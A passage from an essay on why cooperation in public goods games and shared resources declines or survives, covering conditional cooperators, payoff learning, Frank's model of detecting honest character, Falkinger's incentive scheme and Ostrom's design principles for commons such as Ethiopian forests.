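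The same reasoning applies to withdrawal. Suppose ten farmers share a canal and the digging it needs. One never digs, one stops when one other farmer isn't digging, one stops when two aren't, and so on up to nine. Within a few seasons nobody is digging. If the second farmer instead waited until two others weren't digging, the nine who dig would carry on despite the free rider. But if one of those nine then became a free rider too, all the rest would eventually stop.

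The account that blames opportunists is right about the first of these groups, because all ten farmers would keep digging if the free rider were replaced by someone who stopped only when others did. The replacement has to come early, because once everyone has stopped, each farmer sees nine others doing nothing, and replacing the free rider wouldn't restart the digging. An outsider who sees one canal silt up and another stay clear also can't conclude that the farmers on the first canal were more selfish.

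Real groups are often more resilient than this. In *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026) followed 1,589 groups of borrowers in Sierra Leone for up to five years. The members of each group, usually five people, share responsibility for a loan, and none of them can borrow again unless they repay all of it. In 91 per cent of the groups where the researchers interviewed borrowers, at least one member had at some point paid less than their share. One defection set off a series of others in only about 9 per cent of the groups, and about 3 per cent collapsed completely. More often, the other members kept paying or made up the difference. They had a better reason to do so than players in the linear game, because one person's extra payment could save everybody's access to credit.

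### Are people just learning what pays?

People might also withdraw because they gradually learn that contributing loses them money, whereas everything so far assumes that they withdraw because of what others do. In that case free riders would matter much less, since people could learn this in a group without any.

Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, looked for signs of this in 237 public goods games with 17,940 players. Contributions started at 49 per cent on average and fell by 2.4 percentage points a round. If players learn from their earnings, the decline should be fastest where they can most easily see the effect of their own choices. In a large group, a player who contributes more may still earn more that round because the others happened to be generous. Burton-Chellew and West measured how much of the possible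 variation in a player's earnings depends on that player. With *N* players and a return of *r* per token, this share is

$$\frac{1-r}{(1-r)+r(N-1)}.$$

The numerator is the fraction of their starting tokens that a player loses by contributing everything. The second part of the denominator is the most the others can add. With a return of 0.4, the share is one third in the standard four-player game but only 12 per cent with twelve players.

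They first checked that people can learn in this way. They asked 216 participants to put coins into a "black box" and see what came out, without telling them that the box was a public goods game with other players. In groups of three with a return of 0.4, contributions fell from 46 to 15 per cent over 16 rounds. In groups of twelve, or with a return of 0.8, they ended at just over 50 per cent. In the 237 ordinary games, contributions also fell faster where players had more influence over their own earnings. This measure of influence predicted the speed of decline better than several models in which players cared about fairness or group benefits.

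Learning can also explain what happens when the return is above 1 and contributing everything is best for both the player and the group. A selfish or kind person who understood such a game would contribute everything, though a spiteful one might not. Players began by contributing about 66 per cent, and contributions rose faster where players had more influence over their earnings.

The comparison with the fairness models is less decisive, because Burton-Chellew and West assumed that the mix of types stays the same whatever the return or group size. But in the prisoner's dilemmas of Gächter and colleagues, the share of conditional cooperators depended heavily on the payoffs. If fewer people are willing to match others' contributions when contributing costs more, cooperation would also collapse faster in games with a low return, even if every player understood the game perfectly.

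An experiment that changes only what players see avoids this problem. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, had 616 people in Lausanne play nine rounds of the four-player game in fixed groups. After each round, players in some groups saw only what the other members had contributed, some saw only their own earnings, some saw both and some saw nothing. Players who know what the others contributed can work out their own earnings, so showing those earnings as well should make no difference to anyone who understands the game.

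Seeing earnings made a large difference. Contributions fell by 1.9 percentage points a round in groups that saw only contributions, and about 1.5 points a round faster in groups that also saw their earnings. In groups that saw only their earnings, contributions fell from 49 to 18 per cent. Seeing what others had contributed seemed to matter less. Contributions fell about 0.9 points a round faster with this information than with none, a difference that could be due to chance. But only 21 groups saw nothing, and the results are also compatible with an effect of about 2 points, so the experiment does not rule out a substantial reaction to other people's behaviour.

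The players also became less generous to computers, giving them 41 per cent of their tokens before the nine rounds and between 27 and 35 per cent afterwards. Disappointment with other people does not explain this well. When Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked about motives, 54 per cent of those who answered said they had wanted to make as much money as possible for themselves, and 28 per cent said they had wanted to avoid unequal outcomes.

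Learning therefore accounts for a good part of the decline in these games, perhaps more than disappointment does, but probably not all of it. In Zurich, students who filled in their tables after ten rounds produced much the same tables as students who had not yet played, although ten rounds should have taught many of them to write zeros. But Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020), in *The stability of conditional cooperation*, found that willingness to match others declines with experience. A free rider may also speed up learning, because someone who earns more than everyone else is an easy example to copy. Burton-Chellew and West found that contributions generally fell faster when players could see each other's earnings.

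### What happens after a restart?

In 1988 the economist James Andreoni ended a public goods game and then unexpectedly restarted it. Contributions recovered before falling again. Many researchers took this as evidence against the idea that people stop contributing because they learn that it loses them money, since people who had learned this should not start again. Conditional cooperators, however, might well contribute again to give the others a second chance.

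Burton-Chellew (2022), in *The restart effect in social dilemmas shows humans are self-interested not altruistic*, found the same recovery but disputed what it means. The recovery disappeared when players could not see each other's contributions, and so could not influence each other. It still happened when people knew their partners were computers programmed to copy human decisions. He concludes that some people contribute after a restart to encourage others to contribute, so that they themselves profit later, and that some are confused about the payoffs.

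The result with hidden contributions is strong evidence against simple altruism, because an altruist would help whether or not anybody noticed. It is weaker evidence against conditional cooperation, because someone willing to go first to get the whole group cooperating again also has little reason to do so if nobody can see it. The result with computers is harder to explain by conditional cooperation, though some people may have been acting out of habit.

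The Sierra Leone loans provide a test outside the laboratory, because a group that repaid one loan could take out another with mostly the same members. Within each loan, repayments tended to fall from month to month. When continuing groups began their next loan, the share of the scheduled payment they made on time rose by an average of 4.2 percentage points. After each restart, however, repayments declined faster than before. Sabin and colleagues argue that learning cannot explain this, since borrowers who had known the rules and each other for years had little left to learn. They think people lose motivation, and one borrower spoke of members who were "tired of paying".

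At a restart, the group received new money and the lender's staff reminded borrowers of their duties to each other. The money alone probably does not explain the recovery, since groups also became quicker to make a first payment of any size. The reminders may well have mattered, but the data cannot separate their effect from that of starting again. Still, the timing does not fit a group held back by calculating opportunists, because these borrowers paid most reliably just after getting their share of the new loan, when opportunists would do best to stop paying.

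## Why do opportunists and cooperators coexist?

In a mixed group, free riders earn more than contributors. If people copied the highest earners, or if higher earners raised more children, opportunists should have replaced cooperators long ago. Yet most populations seem to contain both.

### The Foole, the knave and the constrained maximiser

Philosophers first asked why an individual should keep an agreement when he would gain by breaking it. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes described a character called the Foole, who thinks it reasonable to break any agreement if he benefits. Hobbes replied that people need allies to survive, and that nobody would knowingly accept an ally who thinks this way. The Foole could get away with cheating only through other people's mistakes, which he cannot sensibly count on. This is a good answer to somebody who cheats openly or often, but a weaker one to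 somebody who cheats once, in secret, for a large gain, because that gain may be worth a small risk of losing allies.

This more careful cheat is Hume's sensible knave, who is generally honest but cheats when it is profitable. Hume admitted that he could hardly hope to convince someone who felt no reluctance about living this way. He thought that honest people value their peace of mind and a good opinion of their own conduct above anything a knave can gain. He added that knaves who mean to cheat in moderation often go too far and lose their reputation. But the first point gives no reason for honesty to a person who doesn't already care about integrity, and the second applies only to knaves with poor judgement or little self-control.

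David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), looked for a reason to cooperate that would persuade even a purely self-interested person. He compared two dispositions. A "straightforward maximiser" breaks an agreement whenever it pays. A "constrained maximiser" keeps agreements with people who seem likely to keep theirs, and otherwise acts like a straightforward maximiser. If people can partly read each other's dispositions, constrained maximisers can make deals that straightforward maximisers miss.

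Suppose two people make a deal that pays 4 each if both keep it and 2 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 6 and the victim 0. Two constrained people recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*. An opportunist fools a constrained person with probability *q*. In all other cases both cheat. If a share *r* of the population is constrained, a constrained person can expect $2 + 2rp - 2(1-r)q$ and an opportunist $2 + 4rq$. The constrained disposition therefore pays better if

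$$\frac{p}{q} > 1 + \frac{1}{r}.$$

*p* has to be more than three times *q* when half the population is constrained, and more than eleven times *q* when only a tenth is.

The main objection is that an opportunist who only looks constrained does better than either type. Binmore (2006), who sides with Hobbes, complains that writers keep reviving the claim that people reliably reveal their dispositions through involuntary facial expressions or other signs, an argument he thought was over.

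Even if Gauthier is right, his argument does not explain why both types survive. With *p* at 60 per cent and *q* at 20 per cent, constrained people do better when they are more than half the population and worse when they are less. If people copied the more successful disposition, everybody would end up with the same one.

### Frank's model

The economist Robert Frank also thought that people can benefit from being honest if others can see that they are. Frank (1987) points out in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* that a blush may give away a lie, but people will trust someone they know blushes when lying. His later book *Passions Within Reason* extended the idea to other emotions. According to the summary in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012), guilt restrains people when they calculate that they would gain by cheating, and anger makes them punish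 a cheat even when they would be better off letting the matter go.

Both types can survive because checking someone's character takes effort, and people make that effort only when they have reason to worry. Using the payoffs above, suppose that honest people always keep their agreements and dishonest people never do. An honest person can deal with whoever comes along, or can give up 1 unit of payoff to check people's characters and be sure of an honest partner.

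If a share *h* of the population is honest, an honest person who doesn't check expects 4*h*. One who checks gets 4 − 1 = 3. Checking is therefore better only if 4*h* is less than 3, or fewer than three quarters of people are honest. Dishonest people get 2 when honest people check, since they can deal only with each other. When nobody checks, they expect 6*h* + 2(1 − *h*), or 2 + 4*h*.

| Share who are honest | Do honest people check? | Honest person earns | Dishonest person earns | Which type spreads? |
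|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Yes | 3 | 2 | Honest |
| 70% | Yes | 3 | 2 | Honest |
| 80% | No | 3.2 | 5.2 | Dishonest |
| 90% | No | 3.6 | 5.6 | Dishonest |

Honest people become more common when they make up less than three quarters of the population and less common when they make up more, so the population settles around that share. Dishonest people earn about 5 when the honest share is just above three quarters and 2 when it is just below. If honest people relaxed their guard in one year out of three, dishonest people would average 3 and neither type would have an advantage. Biologists call this frequency dependence, because how well a type does depends on how common it is. Opportunists do well when they are rare because nobody is looking for them.

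The share of dishonest people equals the cost of checking divided by 4. It is an eighth when checking costs 0.5, a quarter when it costs 1, and three eighths when it costs 1.5. If checking costs nothing, the dishonest disappear. At a cost of 2 or more, an honest person who checks earns no more than dishonest people earn from each other, so honesty never has an advantage. Frank describes the same pattern in *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*. He writes that the more it costs to detect character, the more defectors a society will have, and that if defectors were born with a letter D on their foreheads, they could deal only with each other and would die out.

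In Frank's model, the size of the temptation to cheat does not affect the final mix of honest and dishonest people. If a lone cheat got 60 instead of 6, dishonest people would spread faster when honest people made up more than three quarters of the population, but honest people would still start checking their partners at the same point. In the laboratory, people cheat more when they can gain more by it, because real people change their behaviour and Frank's types are fixed.

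The model also suggests that expelling opportunists would not help for long. If the police removed every dishonest person, honest people would stop checking each other's characters, and the next cheat to arrive would earn 6 while everyone else earned 4. Making characters easier to check would have a more lasting effect.

### How can a conscience spread?

It seems strange that a conscience would evolve, since it makes people turn down profitable chances to cheat. The economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari addressed this puzzle in 1992 with what they called the indirect evolutionary approach. As Ostrom explains, players in these models receive objective payoffs but choose according to their own preferences, which may place extra value on fairness or trustworthiness. The objective payoffs then determine which preferences spread.

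Take a supplier who can ship goods before a customer pays. If the supplier doesn't ship, both get 2. If the supplier ships and the customer pays, both get 4. If the customer keeps the goods without paying, the customer gets 6 and the supplier 0. Some customers would feel guilt worth 3 if they cheated, so cheating is worth only 3 to them and they prefer to pay. Guilt earns them nothing directly, and whether it spreads depends on what suppliers know:

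- If suppliers can see who feels guilt, they ship only to those customers, who get 4 while the others get 2. Guilt spreads.
- If suppliers can't see it, they ship as long as more than half of customers are honest. Customers without guilt then get 6 and the others 4, so guilt becomes rarer until only half the customers feel it. At that point suppliers stop shipping.
- If suppliers can find out by paying 0.4, it is worth their while to check when between 20 and 80 per cent of customers are honest. The honest share then settles at 80 per cent, provided that it starts above 20.

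The third case gives a stable mixture for the same reason as Frank's example, but here people choose whether to cheat, and a conscience influences that choice by changing what they want.

This also helps answer a criticism of Frank. *Emotions as strategic signals* (2004) argues that emotions can commit people to cooperate in assurance games, such as the stag hunt, but not in prisoner's dilemmas. If two people would each feel guilt worth 3 for cheating a partner who cooperated, each prefers to cooperate if the other does, so a game that is a prisoner's dilemma in money becomes a stag hunt once guilt is counted. Each still has to know that the other would feel this guilt, so Frank still has to explain how people recognise a conscience.

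Some philosophers object that evolutionary game theory can explain cooperative behaviour but not morality. *A morality evolutionary game theory can model* replies that if morality consists of emotions, and emotions are states that play a certain role in people's choices, then a model can explain how those emotions evolved. This seems right for guilt, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks morality involves more than having certain emotions.

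### Can people tell who will defect?

In 1993 Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested whether people can recognise cooperators. They put 99 students, previously strangers, into groups of three and let them talk for half an hour. The students knew they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two, and they could make promises, though nothing enforced them. After talking, they predicted each other's choices more accurately than chance. This is a harder test than predicting the behaviour of people who have nothing to hide, because defectors had a reason to look trustworthy.

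Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, combined these results with those of five later studies, three of them their own. The odds that a player predicted cooperation were 2.19 times as high when the partner cooperated as when the partner defected (95 per cent confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57). They left out players who openly said they would defect, whose partners always believed them. The results varied a good deal, and one of their own experiments found no ability to predict cooperation, perhaps because some of its groups had four members and people learned less about each other.

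An odds ratio of 2.19 is worth little in Frank's example. Suppose three quarters of people are honest and others expect 60 per cent of the dishonest ones to cooperate. With that ratio, they would expect about 77 per cent of the honest ones to cooperate. Among the people they trust, 79 per cent would be honest, compared with 75 per cent of the whole population. Dealing only with trusted people would raise an honest person's earnings from 3 to about 3.17, so nobody would pay 1 for this information.

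A first conversation doesn't tell people enough about each other to sustain honesty in the way Frank's theory requires. With these payoffs, honest people earn more than dishonest people only if they are over 50 percentage points more likely to get an honest partner. If trusted people dealt only with each other, and distrusted people did the same, honest people would be less than 3 points more likely to get one. People would need better information, such as a record of past behaviour, or some other reason to be honest, such as the prospect of dealing with each other again.

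They may learn even less when they don't know that a game is coming. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) had 105 students chat in groups of three for ten minutes, then play an unannounced prisoner's dilemma. Each could keep 3 dollars or pass them to a partner, who would receive double. Students passed the money in 66 per cent of cases. They then guessed what their partners had done to them, and got 109 of 206 guesses right, when chance would have given about 108. In 87 per cent of cases they guessed that a partner had treated them as they had treated that partner.

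The students guessed after making their own choices, and Manson and colleagues suggest that some may have adjusted their guesses to justify those choices. But people who watched the conversations on video had no choices to justify. Those who didn't know about the game in advance got 228 of 409 guesses right, compared with 210 expected by chance, and those who did know did no better than chance. An earlier experiment had linked selfish choices to crossing one's arms, leaning back, and touching one's hands and face, but these gestures did not predict choices in this study.

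Photographs seem to be little better as a guide to trustworthiness. A meta-analysis, *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions* (2021), found modest accuracy that was unlikely to be useful in practice. When the political scientist Rick Wilson and the economist Catherine Eckel paid people for correct guesses from photographs, the guesses were still not very accurate. Rice University's *Can you judge trustworthiness based on looks* quotes Wilson as saying that people relied on stereotypes about gender, skin colour and attractiveness.

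The contrast between announced games and small talk suggests that people may be reading intentions more than character. When players know about the game, they can ask for a promise and watch how the other person makes it. A conditional cooperator may show distrust of a particular partner without being an opportunist. Reading intentions helps people decide whom to deal with today, but Frank's argument depends on people recognising a lasting disposition.

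### Could opportunists fake the signals?

Biologists call a visible sign that lets cooperators find each other a "greenbeard". If a sign such as a blush or a warm smile brings profitable deals, opportunists gain by learning to produce it. Frank argues that emotional signs are hard to fake. Manson and colleagues point out that this only delays the problem, because any mutation that let defectors produce the sign as easily as cooperators do would spread.

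Opportunists and cooperators may instead be in an arms race, in which opportunists get better at deceiving and everyone else gets more suspicious. Manson and colleagues cite theoretical work in which such a race leads to frequent cooperation and occasional exploitation, so it could explain coexistence even if every sign can be faked. But *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* suggests that deception might improve faster than detection because a successful defector has so much to gain.

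### Are sociopaths a stable minority?

In 1995 the psychologist Linda Mealey used frequency dependence to explain sociopathy. She proposed that some people inherit a disposition to deceive and exploit others, and that natural selection keeps a small number of them in every population because exploitation benefits the exploiter while it is rare. She thought that other people develop similar behavior because of their circumstances, so their numbers vary between societies.

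Mealey's explanation requires sociopaths to leave more descendants when they are rare than when they are common, which would be very hard to measure. A steady share of sociopaths would not be enough to confirm it. Harmful mutations can also keep a trait in a population, because new ones appear as selection removes the old ones.

The small-talk experiment gives a little evidence on how such people behave, though it used a questionnaire with ordinary students, not a clinical diagnosis. Students who scored higher for callousness and manipulation were less likely to cooperate with partners who had often interrupted them or with whom they had found nothing in common. Manson and colleagues interpret this as selective defection against people who seem to have little value as partners. In one analysis, partners were more likely to expect cooperation from the high scorers, as one would predict if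 such people are charming. But this effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers took gestures into account, which also meant dropping some of the students.

Frequency dependence also doesn't require cheaters to be a separate type of person. Cheating could settle at a quarter of all deals because a quarter of people always cheat, or because everybody cheats in a quarter of their deals. In the online prisoner's dilemmas of Gächter and colleagues, most of the cheating came from people who cooperated at other times, though there may also be a small group like the one Mealey described.

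## Can rules make contributing pay for each person?

If most cheating comes from people who would cooperate under other payoffs, a group may gain more by changing the payoffs than by looking for bad people. Under the incentive account, the remedy is therefore incentive alignment, which means arranging rules and payoffs so that the best choice for the individual is also good for the group. In the four-player game, a player loses 0.6 tokens on each token contributed, or 12 tokens by contributing all 20, and a rule has to make up for that loss.

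### Rewards and fines

Olson's remedy was the selective incentive, a benefit only for people who contribute or a penalty only for people who don't. A trade union may win the same pay rise for everyone in a factory, but it can offer legal help or cheap insurance only to its members.

In the game, a reward of just over 0.6 tokens for each token contributed would make contributing pay if an outsider funded it. If the four players fund the rewards in equal shares, each covers a quarter of their own reward, so the reward has to exceed 0.8 tokens. A selfish player wouldn't volunteer to pay their share either, so the group needs some way to collect it.

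Fines can be cheaper, because a group that makes a believable threat seldom has to carry it out. If the group catches every free rider, a fine of 13 tokens is enough to make a selfish player contribute. If it catches only one in four, the fine has to exceed 48 tokens, but someone who free rides on three contributors has only 44. The group has to catch more than 27 per cent of free riders to deter them with a fine they can pay. Bigger penalties can therefore make up for unreliable policing only to a point.

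### Repeated dealings

People who expect to meet again may contribute without fines. Suppose all four players follow the trigger strategy described earlier, in which one failure to contribute ends cooperation for good. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a player puts on the next round's earnings compared with this round's. δ is low if the player is impatient or the group may soon break up.

A player who always contributes earns 32 in every round, while one who stops earns 44 once and 20 from then on. Contributing is at least as good if

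$$\frac{32}{1-\delta} \ge 44 + \frac{20\,\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{or}\quad \delta \ge \frac{44-32}{44-20} = 0.5.$$

So even wholly selfish players can keep cooperating if the next round matters at least half as much to them as this one, but they won't necessarily do so. If everybody expects the others to give nothing, giving nothing is still the best choice. With the same minimum weight on the next round, the players could also settle on giving 10 tokens each, or 3, and all stop if anyone gives less. In *Analyzing Collective Action*, Ostrom (2009) writes that work on repeated games produced an "explosion" of possible equilibria, from no cooperation to the best outcome for the group. The theory therefore can't predict whether the farmers will end up with a clear canal or a silted one.

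Mistakes make cooperation harder to sustain. Suppose that in each round, each contributor has a 5 per cent chance of being wrongly believed by the others to have withheld. One such mistake ends cooperation for good. The table shows the weight a player must put on the next round if every token in the pot is still multiplied by 1.6.

| Players | Weight needed without mistakes | Chance that a round passes without a mistake | Weight needed with mistakes |
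|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 81% | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 60% | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.61 | 36% | Impossible |
| 80 | 0.62 | 2% | Impossible |

Group size alone raises the requirement only a little. It harms cooperation much more when people can misjudge each other, because a larger group has more chances for a mistake. Even the four players would cooperate for only about five rounds on average before somebody made one. Cooperation could last longer if they responded by withholding it for a few rounds instead of forever, but the milder response would also deter cheating less.

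Cheaters are also harder to identify in larger groups. Ostrom points out that in a two-person game each player can work out from the result what the other did, but with three or more players the result isn't enough. A player who learns only that the pot holds 60 tokens knows that 20 are missing but not who kept them, and can respond only by contributing less, which hurts the honest members too.

Even so, a larger group can sometimes make cooperation easier. *Group size and cooperation among strangers* (Duffy and Xie, 2016) studies a population whose members meet in random, anonymous groups. Players can't single out a cheat, so they may use a "contagious" strategy in which they cooperate until someone in their group defects, then defect against everyone. Defection spreads faster when people meet in larger groups, so a patient player has more to lose by starting it. In the experiment, people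 who played with robots programmed to follow this strategy cooperated more in groups of six than in pairs.

Cooperation fell significantly when humans replaced some of the robots. The payoffs stayed the same, but people could no longer be sure what the others would do. As in a stag hunt, people needed both good incentives and trust in the other players to cooperate.

### Taxing the stingy and paying the generous

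A designed tax can remove this dependence on trust. In 1996 the economist Josef Falkinger proposed a scheme that compares each player's contribution with the average of the others'. A player who gives more than that average receives a payment in proportion to the gap, and a player who gives less pays a charge at the same rate. If the rate is β, player *i* earns

$$\pi_i = 20 - g_i + 0.4\,(g_1+g_2+g_3+g_4) + \beta\,(g_i - \bar g_{-i}),$$

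where $\bar g_{-i}$ is the average contribution of the other three. The payments and charges always add up to zero, so the scheme needs no outside money. One more token costs its contributor 1, returns 0.4 from the pot and brings in β through the scheme. If β is above 0.6, contributing everything is a dominant strategy. The table uses a rate of 0.7.

| Other players who contribute all 20 | Earnings from contributing 20 | Earnings from keeping 20 |
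|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 25.3 | 23.3 |
| 2 | 28.7 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 32.0 | 30.0 |

A player now earns 2 tokens more by contributing, whatever the others do. But a lone free rider still earns 30 tokens while the three contributors earn 28.7 each, so a player who copied the highest earner in the group would free ride too. At a rate above 0.75, contributors earn more than free riders in the same group, so a somewhat higher rate may be safer with players who learn by imitation.

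Bracht, Figuières and Ratto (2004), in *Relative performance of two simple incentive mechanisms in a public good experiment*, note that whoever sets the rate in a game with linear payoffs has to know what the players want. This isn't much of a problem in the four-player game, where everyone gets the same return, because a rate just above 0.75 would work for any return above a quarter of a token, the point at which contributing starts to help the group. It is a bigger problem if members value the public good differently, as farmers at the two ends of a canal might.

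Falkinger, Fehr and Gächter, in *A Simple Mechanism for the Efficient Provision of Public Goods* (2000), tested the scheme in a large series of experiments with different group sizes and payoffs. In one version, each of four players had 50 tokens and earned 5*c* − 0.05*c*² from the *c* tokens they kept, plus 1 for every token that anyone contributed. Each additional token a player keeps is worth less than the one before, so even a selfish player contributes 10 without the scheme. With a rate of two thirds, the predicted contribution rises to 30, and each player's predicted earnings rise from 160 to 200. If everybody gave the same amount, the most each could earn is 205.

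Contributions rose sharply as soon as the scheme began and were fairly close to the Nash equilibrium prediction. This is unusual, since players in ordinary public goods games tend to give more than self-interest predicts. The result suggests that many people respond to a clear incentive whether or not they care about the group.

Bracht and colleagues confirmed the result with pairs of players and compared Falkinger's arrangement with a more voluntary one, in which each player first offers to subsidise the other's contributions. Both raised contributions, but Falkinger's did so more predictably. Everyone played 20 rounds without an arrangement and then 20 with one. Experience usually lowers contributions, so this order probably didn't cause the increase.

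*Institutions and Cooperation* (Jin and colleagues, 2024) gives an idea of how much payoffs usually matter across a much larger set of experiments. It combines 2,340 records of adult strangers playing prisoner's dilemmas and linear public goods games. It measures how well a game aligns individual and group interests by dividing the gain from full cooperation by the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs. The four-player game scores 12/36, or 0.33, and raising the return from 0.4 to 0.7 tokens would bring it to 0.75. In the paper's model, a change of this size goes with a rise in cooperation from, for example, 50 to 59 per cent. In games where players could talk to each other, the rise is only about 2 percentage points.

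Their estimates imply that sanctions would raise cooperation from 50 to about 58 per cent among people who change partners every round, and to about 63 per cent among people who keep the same partners. Group size made no clear difference after adjusting for payoffs. Duffy and Xie describe earlier experiments with groups of 4 to 100 in which larger groups contributed as much as smaller ones, or more, when the return per token stayed the same. Olson's pessimism about large groups therefore seems to fit best where each person's share of the benefit shrinks as the group grows.

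These figures come from comparing different studies, though experiments that varied one feature at a time produced largely the same results. The figures support the claim that incentives matter, but not that they explain nearly everything. All the features in the model combined, including characteristics of the players and the studies, accounted for only about an eighth of the variation in cooperation.

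### Rules that users make

No economist calculates a tax rate for most canals and pastures. The people who use them often make the rules, and some of these rules have lasted for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom compared long-lived arrangements with failed ones and found eight features, which she called design principles, that the successful ones tended to share:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries lie.
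2. The rules suit local conditions, and people who take more from the resource also do more to maintain it.
3. Most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Those who watch the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and rise for serious or repeated offences.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government respects the users' right to organise.
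8. Where the resource is large, small local groups work within larger ones.

One of her cases was the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. Winter feed was limited, and neighbours could easily see how many cows a family kept, so the rule capped each herd without requiring anyone to measure the grass. An official fined those who broke it and kept half of each fine, which gave him a reason to look for offenders.

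Several of the principles shift each person's payoffs in favor of contributing, as incentives in the four-player game have to do. Boundaries keep outsiders from taking what the members save, monitoring raises the chance of catching a free rider, and penalties lower the gain from cheating. Small first penalties also allow for mistakes, since a farmer who missed one day's digging because of illness shouldn't lose his water for good. Other principles, such as letting users change the rules, don't directly alter anyone's payoff, but they may help people find workable rules or make them more willing to obey.

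Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, examined 91 studies relevant to the eight principles and found the principles well supported. They also split three of the principles in two, for example by separating the boundaries of the resource from the boundaries of the group. But most of this evidence comes from comparisons between communities that had chosen their own rules. Communities whose members trust each other may both write better rules and take better care of their forests, in which case trust would explain some of the apparent effect of the rules.

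### Forests in Ethiopia

Researchers in the Bale Mountains of Ethiopia could measure the rules and the people separately. Before 2000, cattle were eating the young trees, and the forest was shrinking by 3 per cent a year. The Oromia state government, with German support, then began giving local groups formal rights to manage blocks of forest as common property. Every group pays rent, and those with fewer young trees pay more. This gives each group a reason to protect its trees. But the group pays the rent, not the member whose cattle eat the trees, so each member can still gain by grazing cattle in the forest while the others keep theirs out.

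The same rent system applied to all the groups, but at the first assessment some had only 13 young trees per hectare while others had over 165. To explain the difference, Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010), in *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, studied 49 of the groups. They used a public goods game to measure how many members were conditional cooperators, and surveys to measure how much effort members put into monitoring the forest. Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators managed their forests more successfully, and monitoring was a key way these members enforced cooperation.

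Those results do not show how much the written rules mattered. In a later study of the programme, *The Interdependence of Formal Rules and Civic Capital in Commons Management*, Rustagi compared groups by how many months a year they banned grazing. In 46 per cent of the groups, a ban lasted two to five months and members monitored compliance. The rest allowed grazing all year. To measure willingness to cooperate, Rustagi had members fill in a contribution table like the one used in Zurich, but with a single anonymous partner.

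Groups did best when they had both a ban and conditional cooperators. A one-standard-deviation increase in the measure combining the two went with 24 more young trees per hectare, compared with an average of 67. Conditional cooperation without a ban made no reliable difference, and a ban without conditional cooperators usually went with fewer trees, though often not significantly fewer. Rustagi calls rules that nobody enforces "paper tigers". Conditional cooperators in groups with a ban spent twice as much time monitoring as those in groups without one, and they thought anyone who damaged the forest was almost certain to be punished.

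Nobody assigned bans or members to groups at random, so some other advantage might explain the difference. The kinds of trees that grew make this less likely. The combination of bans and conditional cooperators was associated with more young broadleaf trees, which cattle eat, but not with more young conifers, which they avoid. Better soil or more rain would probably have helped the conifers too. The association was strongest for *Hagenia abyssinica*, a tree that cattle particularly like. Rustagi found similar results when comparing only groups whose forests border each other.

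This evidence only partly supports the incentive account. The ban mattered, so goodwill wasn't enough. But the same ban worked well in some groups and badly in others, depending on whether the group had people willing to spend their own time enforcing it.

### Can outsiders introduce monitoring?

Randomised trials can test whether monitoring itself causes improvements, because chance decides which communities get it. *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts* (Slough, Rubenson and colleagues, 2021) reports trials in six countries that introduced monitoring in 400 communities and compared them with 347 others.

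| Country | Resource | Communities with monitoring | Communities without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Groundwater | 80 | 40 |
| China | Surface water | 80 | 80 |
| Costa Rica | Groundwater | 81 | 80 |
| Liberia | Forest | 60 | 60 |
| Peru | Forest | 39 | 37 |
| Uganda | Forest | 60 | 50 |

In a brief on the trials, also titled *Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management Across Contexts*, Purohit explains that local people received training and money to monitor the resource and report regularly for at least a year. The community then learned of their findings through flyers or meetings. The researchers measured the results with physical data such as forest loss, water pollution and the electricity used by wells, so they didn't have to rely on people's accounts of their own behaviour.

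Across the six countries, monitoring modestly reduced resource use, and people became more satisfied with the resources and knew more about how to manage them. Monitoring helped most where overuse was most serious. The shared programme did not include new fines, so the improvement came from people watching and reporting, perhaps together with existing penalties.

The researchers tested whether monitoring worked by making people care more about the resource, rather than by making them fear exposure. They asked how strongly people disapproved of harmful behaviour and how willing they were to help protect the resource. These attitudes did not change consistently, becoming stronger in Liberia and weaker in Peru. This fits the incentive account a little better than one based on changed attitudes, although people may also have used less of the resource because they understood the problem better.

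The main objection to the older case studies is that their communities had set up monitoring themselves and so were especially enthusiastic. These trials avoid that problem by choosing communities at random. But the programmes paid the monitors and lasted little more than a year, so the trials don't show whether communities would pay for monitoring themselves once the programmes ended.

### Who makes and enforces the rules?

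The most serious difficulty for the incentive account is that making and enforcing rules is also a collective action problem. Suppose the four players could secure full cooperation by setting up a system of fines. Each would gain 12 tokens a round, whether or not they had helped pay for it. If the system costs less than 12 tokens a round, one player would gain by paying for it alone. If it costs between 12 and 48, the group gains, but no selfish player will pay for it alone, and each would rather leave the cost to the others. Once the fines exist, somebody still has to impose them, and a member who contributes but leaves this work to others is a second-order free rider.

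One reply is that the trigger strategy needs no fines or officials. The players punish a cheat by no longer contributing, which saves them tokens in every later round. This avoids the cost of enforcement, but the players still have to agree on what counts as cheating, and in a large group one misunderstanding can ruin cooperation for everybody.

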